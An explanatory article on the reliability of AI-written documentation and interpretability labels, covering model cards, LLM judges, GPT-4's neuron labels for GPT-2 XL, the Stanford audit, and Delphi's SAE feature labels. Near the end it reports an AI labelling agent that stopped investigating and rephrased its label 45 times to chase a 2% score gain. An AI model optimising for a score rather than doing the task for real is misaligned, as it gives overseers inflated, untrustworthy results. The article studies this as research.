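# Reliability of AI-Written Documentation and Explanations of AI Systems

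## What AI-written documentation covers and how it can be wrong

AI models now write much of the text that people read about other AI systems. This text ranges from a two-word label on one unit inside a neural network to the several-page document that accompanies a model on a download site. The *explainer model* writes the description, and the *target model* is the system it describes. A description is *faithful* if it matches what the target does, and it can sound plausible without being faithful.

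### The kinds of text

The smallest things that explainer models describe are parts inside the network. A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers before it produces words. A part's *activation* is the number, or list of numbers, it produces on a given input. A *neuron* is a single computing unit, with one activation for each position in the input (roughly, each word). To label a neuron, researchers collect passages on which it is highly active and ask an explainer model what they have in common. The answer is usually a phrase, such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s" (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*).

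Many neurons activate on several unrelated things, so a single phrase describes them badly. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is trained to split a model's activations into many directions, few of which are active at once, and is meant to avoid this problem. Each direction is called a *feature*, and an explainer model labels it much as it would a neuron. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) shows a feature that is active on "return to", "circle back" and "forced to retreat". Its label begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". Neurons can still be useful, though. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement.

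A *circuit* is a set of model components that together carry out a task. The standard example comes from the small model GPT-2, given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which it should continue with "Mary". Some components detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. People worked out that account, but Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an AI agent that runs experiments on each component of a circuit and writes such descriptions itself.

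An explainer model can also put a single activation into words. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a model was partway through a rhyming couplet, and the text produced from its activations described a plan to end the line with "rabbit".

Other texts describe the model from outside. A *model card* is a structured document stating what a model is, how its developers trained and tested it, and what people should use it for. A one-line example would be that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, turns any text input into photo-realistic images. A *training pipeline* is the code, settings and data steps that together produce a trained model, and a summary of training code puts part of it into prose. An invented example: "The script removes duplicate documents, then trains for three epochs with a batch size of 32." (An epoch is one pass over the data, and the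 batch size is the number of examples the model processes at a time.)

### Why machines write them

There are too many features for people to label by hand. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a relative of the SAE with up to 30 million features for one commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. A person who spent one minute on each would need 500,000 hours. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of labelling a million features with their explainer model at $200. Circuits have far fewer parts, between 8 and 64 in the tasks that Haklay and colleagues collected, but each part takes several rounds of hypothesis and experiment, and expert time is scarce.

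Model cards are also often missing, mainly from less popular models. Of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, 498 had a card (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*). Across the whole site, 67% of models had one when 1.86 million were studied (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*). The site hosted about 2.67 million models on 28 February 2026 (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Learning From the Best*). In an experiment on 42 models, an expert took about 40 minutes to write a detailed card by hand (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024, *What's documented in AI?*). If a third of models still lack a card, writing the missing ones at that rate would take close to 600,000 hours.

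Simpler automated documentation is already common. Laufer and colleagues found the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically" in the model cards of about 30% of models derived from other models. They suspect this text comes from the software packages people use to adapt models, so much of it was probably filled in from templates rather than written by a language model.

### Four faults

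In a hypothetical example, an explainer model writes a model card for a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The repository's settings file specifies three epochs, and its notes mention that all the reviews are in English. Nothing in the repository mentions duplicates.

- The card gives the number of epochs as five. This is **false**.
- According to the card, the developers removed duplicate reviews before training. This is **unsupported**: it may well be true, but nothing in the repository backs it.
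- The card leaves out the restriction to English, so it is **incomplete**.
- The card describes the model as one that "processes text to produce helpful predictions". This is **true but useless**.

*Confabulation* is specific, fluent content that the source contradicts or does not support. Anthropic shows a case in which text written from an activation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a passage that did not contain it. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) divides errors slightly differently, into "missing" and "extra" information, where "extra" means anything absent from the original, however plausible. This is practical for comparing two documents, but it puts a wrong number of epochs, which has to be corrected, in the same category as a lucky guess about duplicates, which needs evidence or deletion.

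AI-written documentation is often incomplete because its sources are incomplete. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) points out that summarising cannot recover information that nobody wrote down. A detailed summary of sparse documentation is therefore suspect. When Toma and colleagues had a model rearrange existing cards into a standard template, they instructed it to write "Not available." wherever the original lacked the information. Without such an instruction, a model may invent something to put under an empty heading.

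Uselessness is harder to identify because it depends on the reader. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) says that feature labels in ordinary language can be so vague and inconsistent that people have to relabel the features by hand. Feldhus and Kopf add that a description can be accurate and still incomprehensible. Someone has to try to use the text to find this fault, because comparing it with a source or a network won't reveal it.

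Errors do more damage when nothing warns the reader. A statement is *confidently wrong* if it is false or unsupported and either carries no hedge or received a high score from the system that produced it. To measure this, an evaluator must first decide what to count as one claim and what qualifies as a hedge or a high score. Toma and colleagues split each sentence into separate claims, so the line about Stable Diffusion became three (what type of model it is, that its images are photo-realistic, that it accepts any text), and the median card contained 69 claims. A neuron label is a bare phrase with no room for "possibly", so an evaluator can judge its confidence only by its score.

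The rate of confident errors also depends on which claims are counted. Suppose a card contains 100 claims, 50 of them are hedged, and 10 of the unhedged ones are wrong. Confident errors then make up 10% of all claims but 20% of the unhedged claims, which are the ones a reader is likely to rely on.

### What to check a text against

A *source document* is the easiest reference to use. An evaluator can compare a model card with the paper that introduced the model, or a description of an activation with the passage the model was processing. This shows whether the source supports the text, but not whether the text is true, since the paper may itself be wrong.

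The *code* is the reference for checking a summary of a training pipeline and some lines of a model card. It shows what the instructions are, but the developers may have run a different version or changed a setting by hand when they ran it.

Labels and circuits can be checked against the network's behaviour in two ways. One is to predict from the label which new passages will activate the neuron or feature, then see whether they do. The other is a *causal test*, which involves changing part of the model and seeing whether its behaviour changes as the description predicts. The two methods can give different results. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation when it is active, but the passages that activate it have no simple description. A label written from those passages would miss the feature's simple effect on the model's output. Ameisen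 and colleagues, who compute their circuit diagrams from a more interpretable stand-in for the model, checked the diagrams with causal tests and found that they generally agreed, with some deviations.

To save effort, evaluators sometimes compare an AI-written account of a circuit with one that human experts published earlier, treating the human account as the reference. Haklay and colleagues found that such human accounts can be subjective or incomplete, so a mismatch is not always an error in the AI's account. AI-written descriptions of activations can also be hard to check. Readers can easily catch invented details about the input by rereading it, but Anthropic acknowledges that claims about the model's internal reasoning are harder to verify.

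Documentation also covers the *developer's intentions*, such as what the model is for, which uses the developers wanted to rule out, and why they dropped a dataset. Model cards have sections for these things, but often no file records them. Some facts about a model's history also often go unrecorded. Chae and colleagues note that many models learn from the outputs or judgements of other models, and that their cards rarely disclose this in any standard way. An explainer model can only infer such matters from what is in the repository. A reader can check these inferences by asking the developer, who may not remember.

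### Precision and recall

An evaluator who tests a label by using it to make predictions can measure *precision*, the share of predicted cases that are real, and *recall*, the share of real cases that were predicted. Feldhus and Kopf call roughly the same two measures "purity" and "coverage".

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a neuron that activates on loud sounds, in phrases such as "loud bang". As an invented example, suppose the neuron is active on 20 of 1,000 passages. A reader who has only the label "loud sounds" picks out 25 passages, and the neuron is active on 15 of them. Precision is 15/25, or 60%, and recall is 15/20, or 75%. The reader has classified 98.5% of the passages correctly, but this is only slightly better than the 98% they would get by predicting that the neuron is never active.

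A feature's label can be too narrow or too broad. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer model given only the strongest activations tends to write specific labels that miss much of what the feature does, which lowers recall. When the model is given examples from across the whole range of activation strengths, the label can be too broad, which lowers precision.

A label's score depends as much on the mix of passages in the test as on the label itself. In *Sparse Transformer*, the grader sorts 20 passages per neuron, 10 active and 10 silent, and the average accuracy is 0.866. The invented label above would score about the same on that test. It catches 75% of active passages and wrongly flags about 1% of silent ones (10 of 980), so its expected accuracy is 87%. Its precision would be around 99% on the balanced sample, compared with 60% on the original thousand passages, because the balanced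 sample leaves out nearly all the silent passages the label could wrongly flag.

This problem is worse for SAE features, which are active in fewer than 0.01% of contexts, according to Paulo and colleagues. If the hit rate and false-alarm rate stayed the same, fewer than one in a hundred predicted activations would be correct.

### LLM judges

Millions of labels or cards are too many for people to write or check by hand, so evaluators often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's text. The judge may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote the text.

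Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) show in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that a model judging multiple-choice answers marks a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same one. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third for random choice. As a result, judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. They also underrated stronger models, because they marked right answers wrong when their own answers differed.

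Adding more judges helps less than one would hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models pick the better of two responses and measured how far their errors coincided. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation $\bar\rho$, they estimate the number of independent judges that would carry the same evidence as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

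The errors of ten judges built on small open models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were much more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Mixing strong and weak judges gave more independent evidence, though not always a more accurate verdict.

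The evidence does not show that shared training data explains all of this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between LLM judges and a different type of automatic grader. The LLM judges repeated nearly all of one such grader's confident errors. Possible explanations included shared training, unstated grading conventions and disagreement among the human raters, but the data could not separate them.

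None of these experiments graded documentation, where the problem's importance depends on what the judge does. In *Sparse Transformer*, GPT-4o-mini both writes each label and applies it, but its predictions are checked against the neuron's real activations. A label can still score well if only GPT-4o-mini would read it that way, and a person reading "loud sounds" might predict quite different passages. When a judge decides whether the source supports a model card, its verdict is the measurement, with no similar independent check. Hossain and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both recommend measuring the judge's errors on examples with trusted answers. For a model card, that means having a person check some of the claims by hand.

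## GPT-4's explanations of the neurons in GPT-2 XL

In May 2023 OpenAI published a written label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4, then the company's newest model, wrote and graded all of the labels. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, and much of the later work on automatic labels builds on it.

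### Explain, simulate, score

The method has three steps, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, go through in detail.

To *explain* a neuron, the researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text and kept the 20 on which the neuron was most active. They showed these to GPT-4, with the neuron's activation next to each token (a word or part of a word), and asked for a short description of what the neuron activates on. They had found that strongly activating text led to better explanations than random text.

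To *simulate* the neuron, they gave GPT-4 the explanation and a piece of text without the activations, and asked it to guess the activation on every token. If the explanation is "years" and the text is "Castro took power in Cuba in 1959", GPT-4 should guess a high number for "1959" and close to zero for every other word.

They *scored* the explanation by computing the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. The score is 1 if the guesses rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

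Bills and colleagues also had a causal score. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how far GPT-2 XL's next-token predictions moved, using a standard distance between probability distributions (the Jensen-Shannon divergence). Then they compared this with how far the predictions move when the neuron stays at its average value throughout:

$$\text{ablation score} = 1-\frac{D_{\text{simulated}}}{D_{\text{average}}}$$

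A perfect simulation scores 1, and one no better than a constant scores 0. Calculating this score takes a lot of computing, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people preferred the higher-scoring explanations, in case GPT-4 was writing ones that only GPT-4 could use.

A score of 0.8 means that the guesses account for about two-thirds of the variance in the neuron's activations (0.8 squared) on a small sample of text, half of it chosen because the neuron is very active there. It does not mean that the label is right 80% of the time. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the work that, according to GPT-4, such a label accounts for most of what the neuron does when it is most active.

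The vast majority of labels scored poorly. Atkinson and Feucht report an average of 0.147 in layer 10, and scores were lower still in deeper layers and in larger target models. More than 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI found most of those neurons "not very interesting". OpenAI also warned that even a high-scoring label describes a correlation and might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. A label also doesn't explain the neuron's function. For example, a neuron that activates on full stops might signal that a capital letter comes next, or it might count sentences.

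### The Stanford audit

Later that year, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the highest-scoring of these labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They drew a random sample of 300 from the about 1,700 neurons (0.6% of the total) with a score of at least 0.8.

They took each label to mean that the neuron is active on everything the label covers and on nothing else. A neuron labeled "years between 2000 and 2003" should therefore be active on "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", and inactive on "pizza" and "$5.75". They counted any activation above zero as active.

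For each label, the researchers built two sets of sentences. For the first, GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, listed 20 words or phrases that the label covers, and each went into its own sentence. If the neuron was not active on one of these, the label was wrong to include it. For the second, they searched a large body of text for passages on which the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the label covered them. If it didn't, the label was incomplete. The researchers checked GPT-3.5's work by hand and found more than 95% of the sentences valid. They removed the faulty and ambiguous ones, and used ordinary code instead of GPT-3.5 for labels about spelling, which language models handle badly.

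Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. The average F1 score, which combines the two and is low if either is low, was 0.56. So on average, a neuron did not activate on about a third of the things its label covered, and the label left out about half of the things that activated the neuron.

Some of the errors are strange. A neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, labeled as responding to four-digit years, was active on "1959" but not on "2003". A third, supposedly for the names of mathematicians, scientists and artists, was active on Einstein but not on Stephen Hawking.

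The labels were far from random, though. When Huang and colleagues paired labels with randomly chosen neurons, F1 was zero. They also took groups of neurons with similar labels and trained a weighted sum of their activations to detect the concept. Sixteen such neurons reached an F1 of 0.73, but sixteen random neurons reached 0.69 after the same training, so at that size the labels barely helped in choosing neurons.

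In fairness, OpenAI never said the labels cover everything. GPT-4 saw only each neuron's strongest activations, and some of the cases it missed may have been faint ones. This could explain a good part of the low recall, but not the low precision, because counting faint activations as successes makes high precision easier to achieve.

### How a half-wrong label gets a perfect score

Huang and colleagues use an example to explain how a bad label can score well. If a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001", half of the label is wrong.

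GPT-4 simulates the neuron on ten excerpts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five random ones. The five top excerpts contain "2000", and the simulation gets them right. The mistake matters only if "2001" turns up in one of the random excerpts. If 0.1% of all excerpts contain it, the probability of that is

$$1-(1-0.001)^5 \approx 0.005,$$

or about one in 200. In the other 199 cases the label can get a perfect score. The audit's test gives "2001" as much space as "2000", so it puts the precision of the same label at 0.50.

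This ignores that text mentioning 2000 is more likely than random text to mention 2001 as well. If one in ten of the top excerpts did, there would be a 41% chance of finding "2001" in at least one of the five. But that would hardly change the score. If each top excerpt contains "2000" once and the simulation predicts only "on" or "off", a single "2001" lowers the correlation from 1 to about 0.91, and it takes three to bring the score below 0.8.

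Among the 300 labels, the correlation between OpenAI's score and F1 was −0.1, which is hard to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. This suggests there is little benefit in preferring a label that scored 0.95 to one that scored 0.82. Every neuron in the sample had scored at least 0.8, so the result can't show whether a label with a score of 0.9 is better than one with a score of 0.2.

### Swapping activations

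The audit's second test was causal. For example, the model should continue the prompt "The year after 2000 is" with "2001". The test records the activation of a neuron labeled "years" on this prompt, then runs the model on "The year after 2023 is" with that neuron set to the recorded value and everything else left alone. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses for this task, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001, so an answer of 2024 means that it doesn't.

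In their experiments, Huang and colleagues used broader concepts (numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations) that together cover about 80,000 of the labels. Tasks included naming a country's capital, converting miles to kilometres and putting a verb into the past tense. For each concept, they ranked the neurons by OpenAI's score, swapped the top 1%, then the top 6%, and so on up to all of them, and counted how often the answer changed as it should. They did the same with neurons in random order, and with neurons ranked by how well their activations matched the concept in the test sentences, ignoring the labels.

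Neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels did about as well as neurons chosen at random. The labels beat random choice only for numbers, and even there they did far worse than ranking neurons by their activations. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons in that ranking accounted for 80% of the causal effect. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping one neuron changed the answer.

The failure of single-neuron swaps is weak evidence against the labels. A neuron might detect years, but if hundreds of others do too, swapping one would change nothing. The comparison between rankings is stronger evidence. Many of the neurons that mattered for these tasks could be found with a simple statistic, but most could not be found with the labels. This result matters more to someone who wants to edit a model, because they need to know which neurons to change.

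### Better explainers and wider tests

Later methods improved on GPT-4's labels but kept the same basic approach. Transluce, an interpretability organisation, trained an explainer and a simulator for the task, had the explainer write several descriptions of each neuron, and kept the best one. These descriptions are still based on the passages on which the neuron is most active.

The original method is still available, with newer explainer models, on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing the internals of models. For one neuron in GPT-2 Small, GPT-4 Turbo's label is "words that indicate personal names or locations", while GPT-5's mentions a particular basketball player and sequences of repeated numerals. Neither label has a score, so a visitor has to look at the activations to choose between them.

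Simulation also became less popular because of its cost. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that earlier methods cost around $200,000 for 1.5 million features, and researchers working on SAEs turned to cheaper tests called detection and fuzzing.

Some of the most careful work on testing neuron labels concerns image models. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes a neuron as a weighted mixture of several concepts, because many neurons have roles that do not appear in their strongest activations. In a simulation test, these mixtures got ablation scores more than three times as high as those of earlier descriptions.

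People can also do the grading. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues point out in *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) that earlier studies with paid raters mostly showed them the inputs that activated a neuron most and asked whether the label fitted. This measures only recall, so a label as broad as "objects" will pass if every picture in the test activates the neuron. In their own study, raters judge pictures from the whole range of activations, and the label's score is the correlation between their judgements and the neuron's activations.

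*Beyond Top Activations* keeps testing affordable by choosing the most informative pictures and combining the noisy ratings statistically. With three raters and 180 pictures per neuron, testing a label costs about $2.20, and the paper estimates an expected error of 20–25% in the correlation. At that price, testing one label for every neuron in GPT-2 XL would cost nearly $680,000.

When Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the raters with an automatic simulator, the best method reached a correlation of only 0.24 on one image model and 0.30 on another, and the worst reached 0.09 and 0.02. The best method, which the raters also ranked first, was the one from *Linear Explanations*, restricted here to a single concept per neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues think it did best because it was the only one designed to explain the whole range of activations.

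### The dispute over single neurons

By then many researchers had given up on neurons as a unit of analysis. In October 2023, Anthropic (2023) called the neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding because so many neurons are *polysemantic* (active on several seemingly unrelated things). The standard example was a neuron in an image model active on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In August 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still assumed that neurons are polysemantic.

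Two months later, one of the people behind the 2023 labels argued the opposite. Nick Cammarata came up with the idea of having GPT-4 explain neurons, and by 2026 he was at the interpretability company Goodfire. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) recalls that the old project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata now counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

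He asks readers not to rely too heavily on the 90% figure, which depends on how weak an activation has to be before it no longer counts and on what counts as one job. He also thinks that many neurons looked polysemantic because of poor tools. For example, one neuron that is active on text about the Titanic also seemed to have unrelated jobs. In many of the apparently unrelated passages, the next word was "boat", which the labelling tool didn't detect because it used only the preceding text.

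The essay got a lot of attention and some sharp criticism. Christopher Potts of Stanford, one of the audit's five authors, called it little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far. Zhengxuan Wu, another of the audit's authors, had meanwhile moved closer to Cammarata's view. Wu had worked on the study of neuron circuits by Arora and colleagues, which found that neurons split up a model's activity as sparsely as SAE features do.

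Goodfire followed the essay with a paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents experimented on neurons in another Qwen model and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a causal test similar to OpenAI's ablation score, the researchers switched a neuron off and then substituted simulated activations, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions could also be used to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

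These results are much better than any for GPT-4's labels, but they don't resolve the problem found in the audit. Random text seldom contains near misses, so a judge with the label "the years 2000 and 2001" would do very well at separating passages about 2000 from random ones. The label can get a perfect score from OpenAI's method for the same reason. The simulation result applies only to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that these have most of the effect in the model, and they accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

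A third piece of evidence is *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme. It examines both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, since a neuron that adds only one concept at a time could still add different concepts in different contexts.

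Shone and Dunlap's best example is a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on two seemingly unrelated kinds of text, one about a password-cracking program and the other about the Gospels. In both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to produce the word "John", since the program is called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel is John. The neuron's automatic description covers only when it activates and doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which agrees with the audit's failure to change an answer through any single neuron.

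Labels like these already have some practical value. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap detected harmful text using neurons chosen partly by their automatic descriptions. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained for the task.

Even if each neuron has a clear role, a model may use too many neurons for anyone to read all their labels. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs on each token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A reader would need a label for each of those neurons to understand one token from the largest model. The study did not test whether the labels are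 true, and inneratom-ai plans a separate check of Cammarata's 90%.

### Explainer, score or neuron

Most of the 2023 labels scored badly, and many of those that scored well were still wrong. The scoring method gave false confidence in the high scorers, mainly because its ten excerpts hardly ever contained the cases that would have exposed a label as too broad. The correlation, which Oikarinen and colleagues also use, was less at fault. OpenAI's method was not unusual in giving false confidence. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen and Yan, 2025) found that many common measures give the same score after massive changes to the data recording which inputs contain the concept.

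A stricter score would have caught the bad labels, but it wouldn't have made GPT-4 write better ones. OpenAI found that people wrote better explanations than GPT-4, and that GPT-4's scores rose when it had to think of counterexamples and revise. The short-phrase format was also part of the problem. More than 30% of the labels contain the words "related to", and Huang and colleagues question whether a label like "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. They would prefer explanations in something like a programming language.

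There is also evidence that the neurons themselves contribute to the low scores. Bills and colleagues adjusted *directions*, which are weighted combinations of neurons, until GPT-4 could explain them well. In layer 10, the directions reached an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for single neurons, using the same explainer and scoring. This comparison favors the directions because the procedure selected them for high scores, and a high score did not guarantee a good label. But OpenAI also found that scores improved when it trained the target model with a different activation function (the formula that turns a neuron's input into its activation), which also suggests that the network contributes to the low scores.

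The 2026 work can't show how much of the problem came from GPT-4 and how much from the neurons themselves, because the target models, the explainers and the tests all changed together. A cleaner experiment would be to have one of the new agents label the audit's 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL, then repeat the audit on those labels. If F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.9, GPT-4 was the main problem. If F1 hardly changed, those neurons probably don't have short, accurate descriptions.

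## Automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features

SAE features should be easier to label than neurons, but there are far more of them, so each label has to be cheap to produce. Delphi, an open-source library from EleutherAI, is a standard tool for writing and scoring the labels.

### How Delphi writes and scores a label

Delphi first runs the target model on a large body of text and records where each feature is active. Paulo and colleagues, who describe the method, used 10 million tokens. Delphi then gives an explainer model (Llama 3.1 70B in their experiments) 40 passages in which the feature is active, each 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. It prompts the explainer to describe the common pattern concisely. Features that depend on longer stretches of text are likely to get poor labels. Features that are not active anywhere in the sample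 get no label, and these made up 15% of the features in one SAE with 131,000 features per layer.

A scorer model then uses the label as a yes-or-no rule, in two different tests.

In *detection*, the scorer reads five passages at a time and decides for each one whether the feature is active anywhere in it. If the label is about positions in American football, specifically the tight end, the scorer should mark the feature as active in a passage about "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski" and inactive in one about the names of the months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

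In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether they match the feature's label. The answer is yes if "tight end" is marked, but no if "about" is marked in a sentence on offensive line coaches, even though the sentence's topic fits the label.

Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 100 active and 100 inactive passages, so guessing would get about 50% right. They drew equal numbers of active passages from each tenth of the feature's range of activation strengths. Detection costs about $590 for 100,000 features, with Llama as the scorer and 100 passages per feature. The simulation method that OpenAI used on GPT-2 XL would cost at least $3,600.

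The two scores can differ. A label about verbs that link a subject to further information scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognise "is" as the right kind of word once it was marked, but nearly every English sentence contains such a verb, so the label did not help it pick out the sentences that activated the feature.

Scores also depend on which passages the explainer sees. One feature is active on "buffer", but also on "Buffy" and "buffet". A label written from its strongest activations covered only buffers and scored 0.74 on detection, while one written from the whole range of activations also mentioned "buff" and "Buffy" and scored 0.93. For a feature about food and leftovers, the label written from the strongest activations was better, scoring 0.89. The label written from the whole range was a vague statement about words near prepositions and articles, and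 it scored 0.54. *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels* reports a small experiment on 40 features of a larger model. Labels written from the five strongest activations scored near chance on the next ten, as did labels made with natural language autoencoders, which put activations into words.

Like OpenAI's method, Delphi tests with random passages, which seldom contain near misses, so the test can't show whether the feature is active on every use of the word "buffer" or only on its use in chemistry.

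### Fifty labels checked by hand

Parkhamchuk and Payne checked some of Delphi's labels by hand in a project for SPAR, a research programme, in autumn 2025. They took the first 50 features of an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 label them through Delphi. They compared these labels with human-written ones for the same features.

A label passed if it covered most of the feature's activations, fit into one or two brief sentences, stayed accurate on edge cases and weak activations, had clear boundaries, and mentioned any obvious effect the feature had on the output. Nineteen labels failed to meet these criteria.

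| Fault | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A long list of tokens that missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Missed that the feature concerns the output | 7 | A description of the preceding text, for a feature that anticipates a word related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for a feature active on tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words on weekdays and time ranges, for a feature about dates and times in event announcements |

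In the same sample of 50 labels, 38% failed and 4% were false. A reader who sees only one of these figures will either think Delphi is wrong far more often than it is or think nearly all its labels are fine.

Even the 4% depends on which labels count as false. Parkhamchuk and Payne count the output features separately from the factual errors, but elsewhere they call the labels for such features wrong. If those labels count as false, the share rises to 18%. A label that is too broad is also partly false by the standard of the GPT-2 XL audit, which took a label to imply activation on everything it covers. The sample is also small, at 50 features. If it is treated as random, the 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 52% for failed labels and about 1% to 13% for false ones.

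### Why did the experts score worse?

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an AI agent to fix these faults. It could write test sentences to disprove its own hypotheses, look up which tokens a feature makes more likely, and *steer* the model, which means raising or lowering a feature's activation while the model writes. They compared its labels with Delphi's, and with labels by human interpretability researchers who could run similar tests on Neuronpedia. These are the average scores on 27 features:

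| Labels by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Best on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 1 feature |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 13 features |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 13 features |

(The embedding score measures whether a small model places the label closer in meaning to active passages than to inactive ones.)

The experts' labels were only 8 points better than guessing on detection. One explanation is that the scores are flawed. For one feature, Delphi's label was the phrase "so far", which scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label scored 59%, although the expert had noticed that the feature is active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date".

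The expert's label should have scored about as well as Delphi's. If half of the test sentences were active, a label that got 97.5% right missed at most one active sentence in 20, so "thus far" and "to date" must have been rare in the test. Anyone applying the expert's label would still mark sentences containing "so far" as active. If both labels were tested on similar sentences, most of the difference in their scores must come from how the scorer read the longer label.

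Labels that describe a feature's output are also at a disadvantage, because detection tests only how well a label matches the input. For a feature that anticipates words related to applications, the expert's label described that output and scored 55%, while Delphi's label described the input and scored 85.5%.

The agent's behaviour also suggests that the scores reward the wrong things. On one feature, it stopped investigating and rephrased its label 45 times in pursuit of a 2% gain. It rarely used steering, which didn't improve its scores. Both the agent and Delphi did worse than a simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label.

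Another explanation is that many features have no clean description. Parkhamchuk and Payne see weak evidence for this. The best label from any method scored an average of 91.6% on features whose activations were concentrated on one token, compared with 76.7% on the most diffuse features. Weak activations, which make up more than 98% of the total, also tend to look much noisier than the strongest ones. The lack of a clean description could explain why no method does well on diffuse features, but it can't explain the gap between methods, because the experts still scored only 70.0% on the most concentrated features.

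It may also be that **the experts wrote poor labels**. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider them better than Delphi's, but they judge them by the criteria the experts were trying to satisfy. People can evidently write labels that score well, since the human-written labels that Paulo and colleagues tested scored about as well as labels by Llama and Claude. The near-tie on embedding suggests that the experts identified the right subject matter, though embedding is the crudest of the three scores. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, its correlation with human ratings of labels was only 0.32, compared with 0.59 for detection and 0.69 for fuzzing.

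The first explanation seems most likely to account for the gap between the experts and Delphi, and the second for the low maximum scores on diffuse features. Having people do the detection test with all three sets of labels would help show whether this is right. If people also did badly with the experts' labels, the problem would be in the labels.

These results all come from one layer of one small model, and the authors did the grading in the audit themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote and scored the automatic labels, which may have favoured them over the experts' labels.

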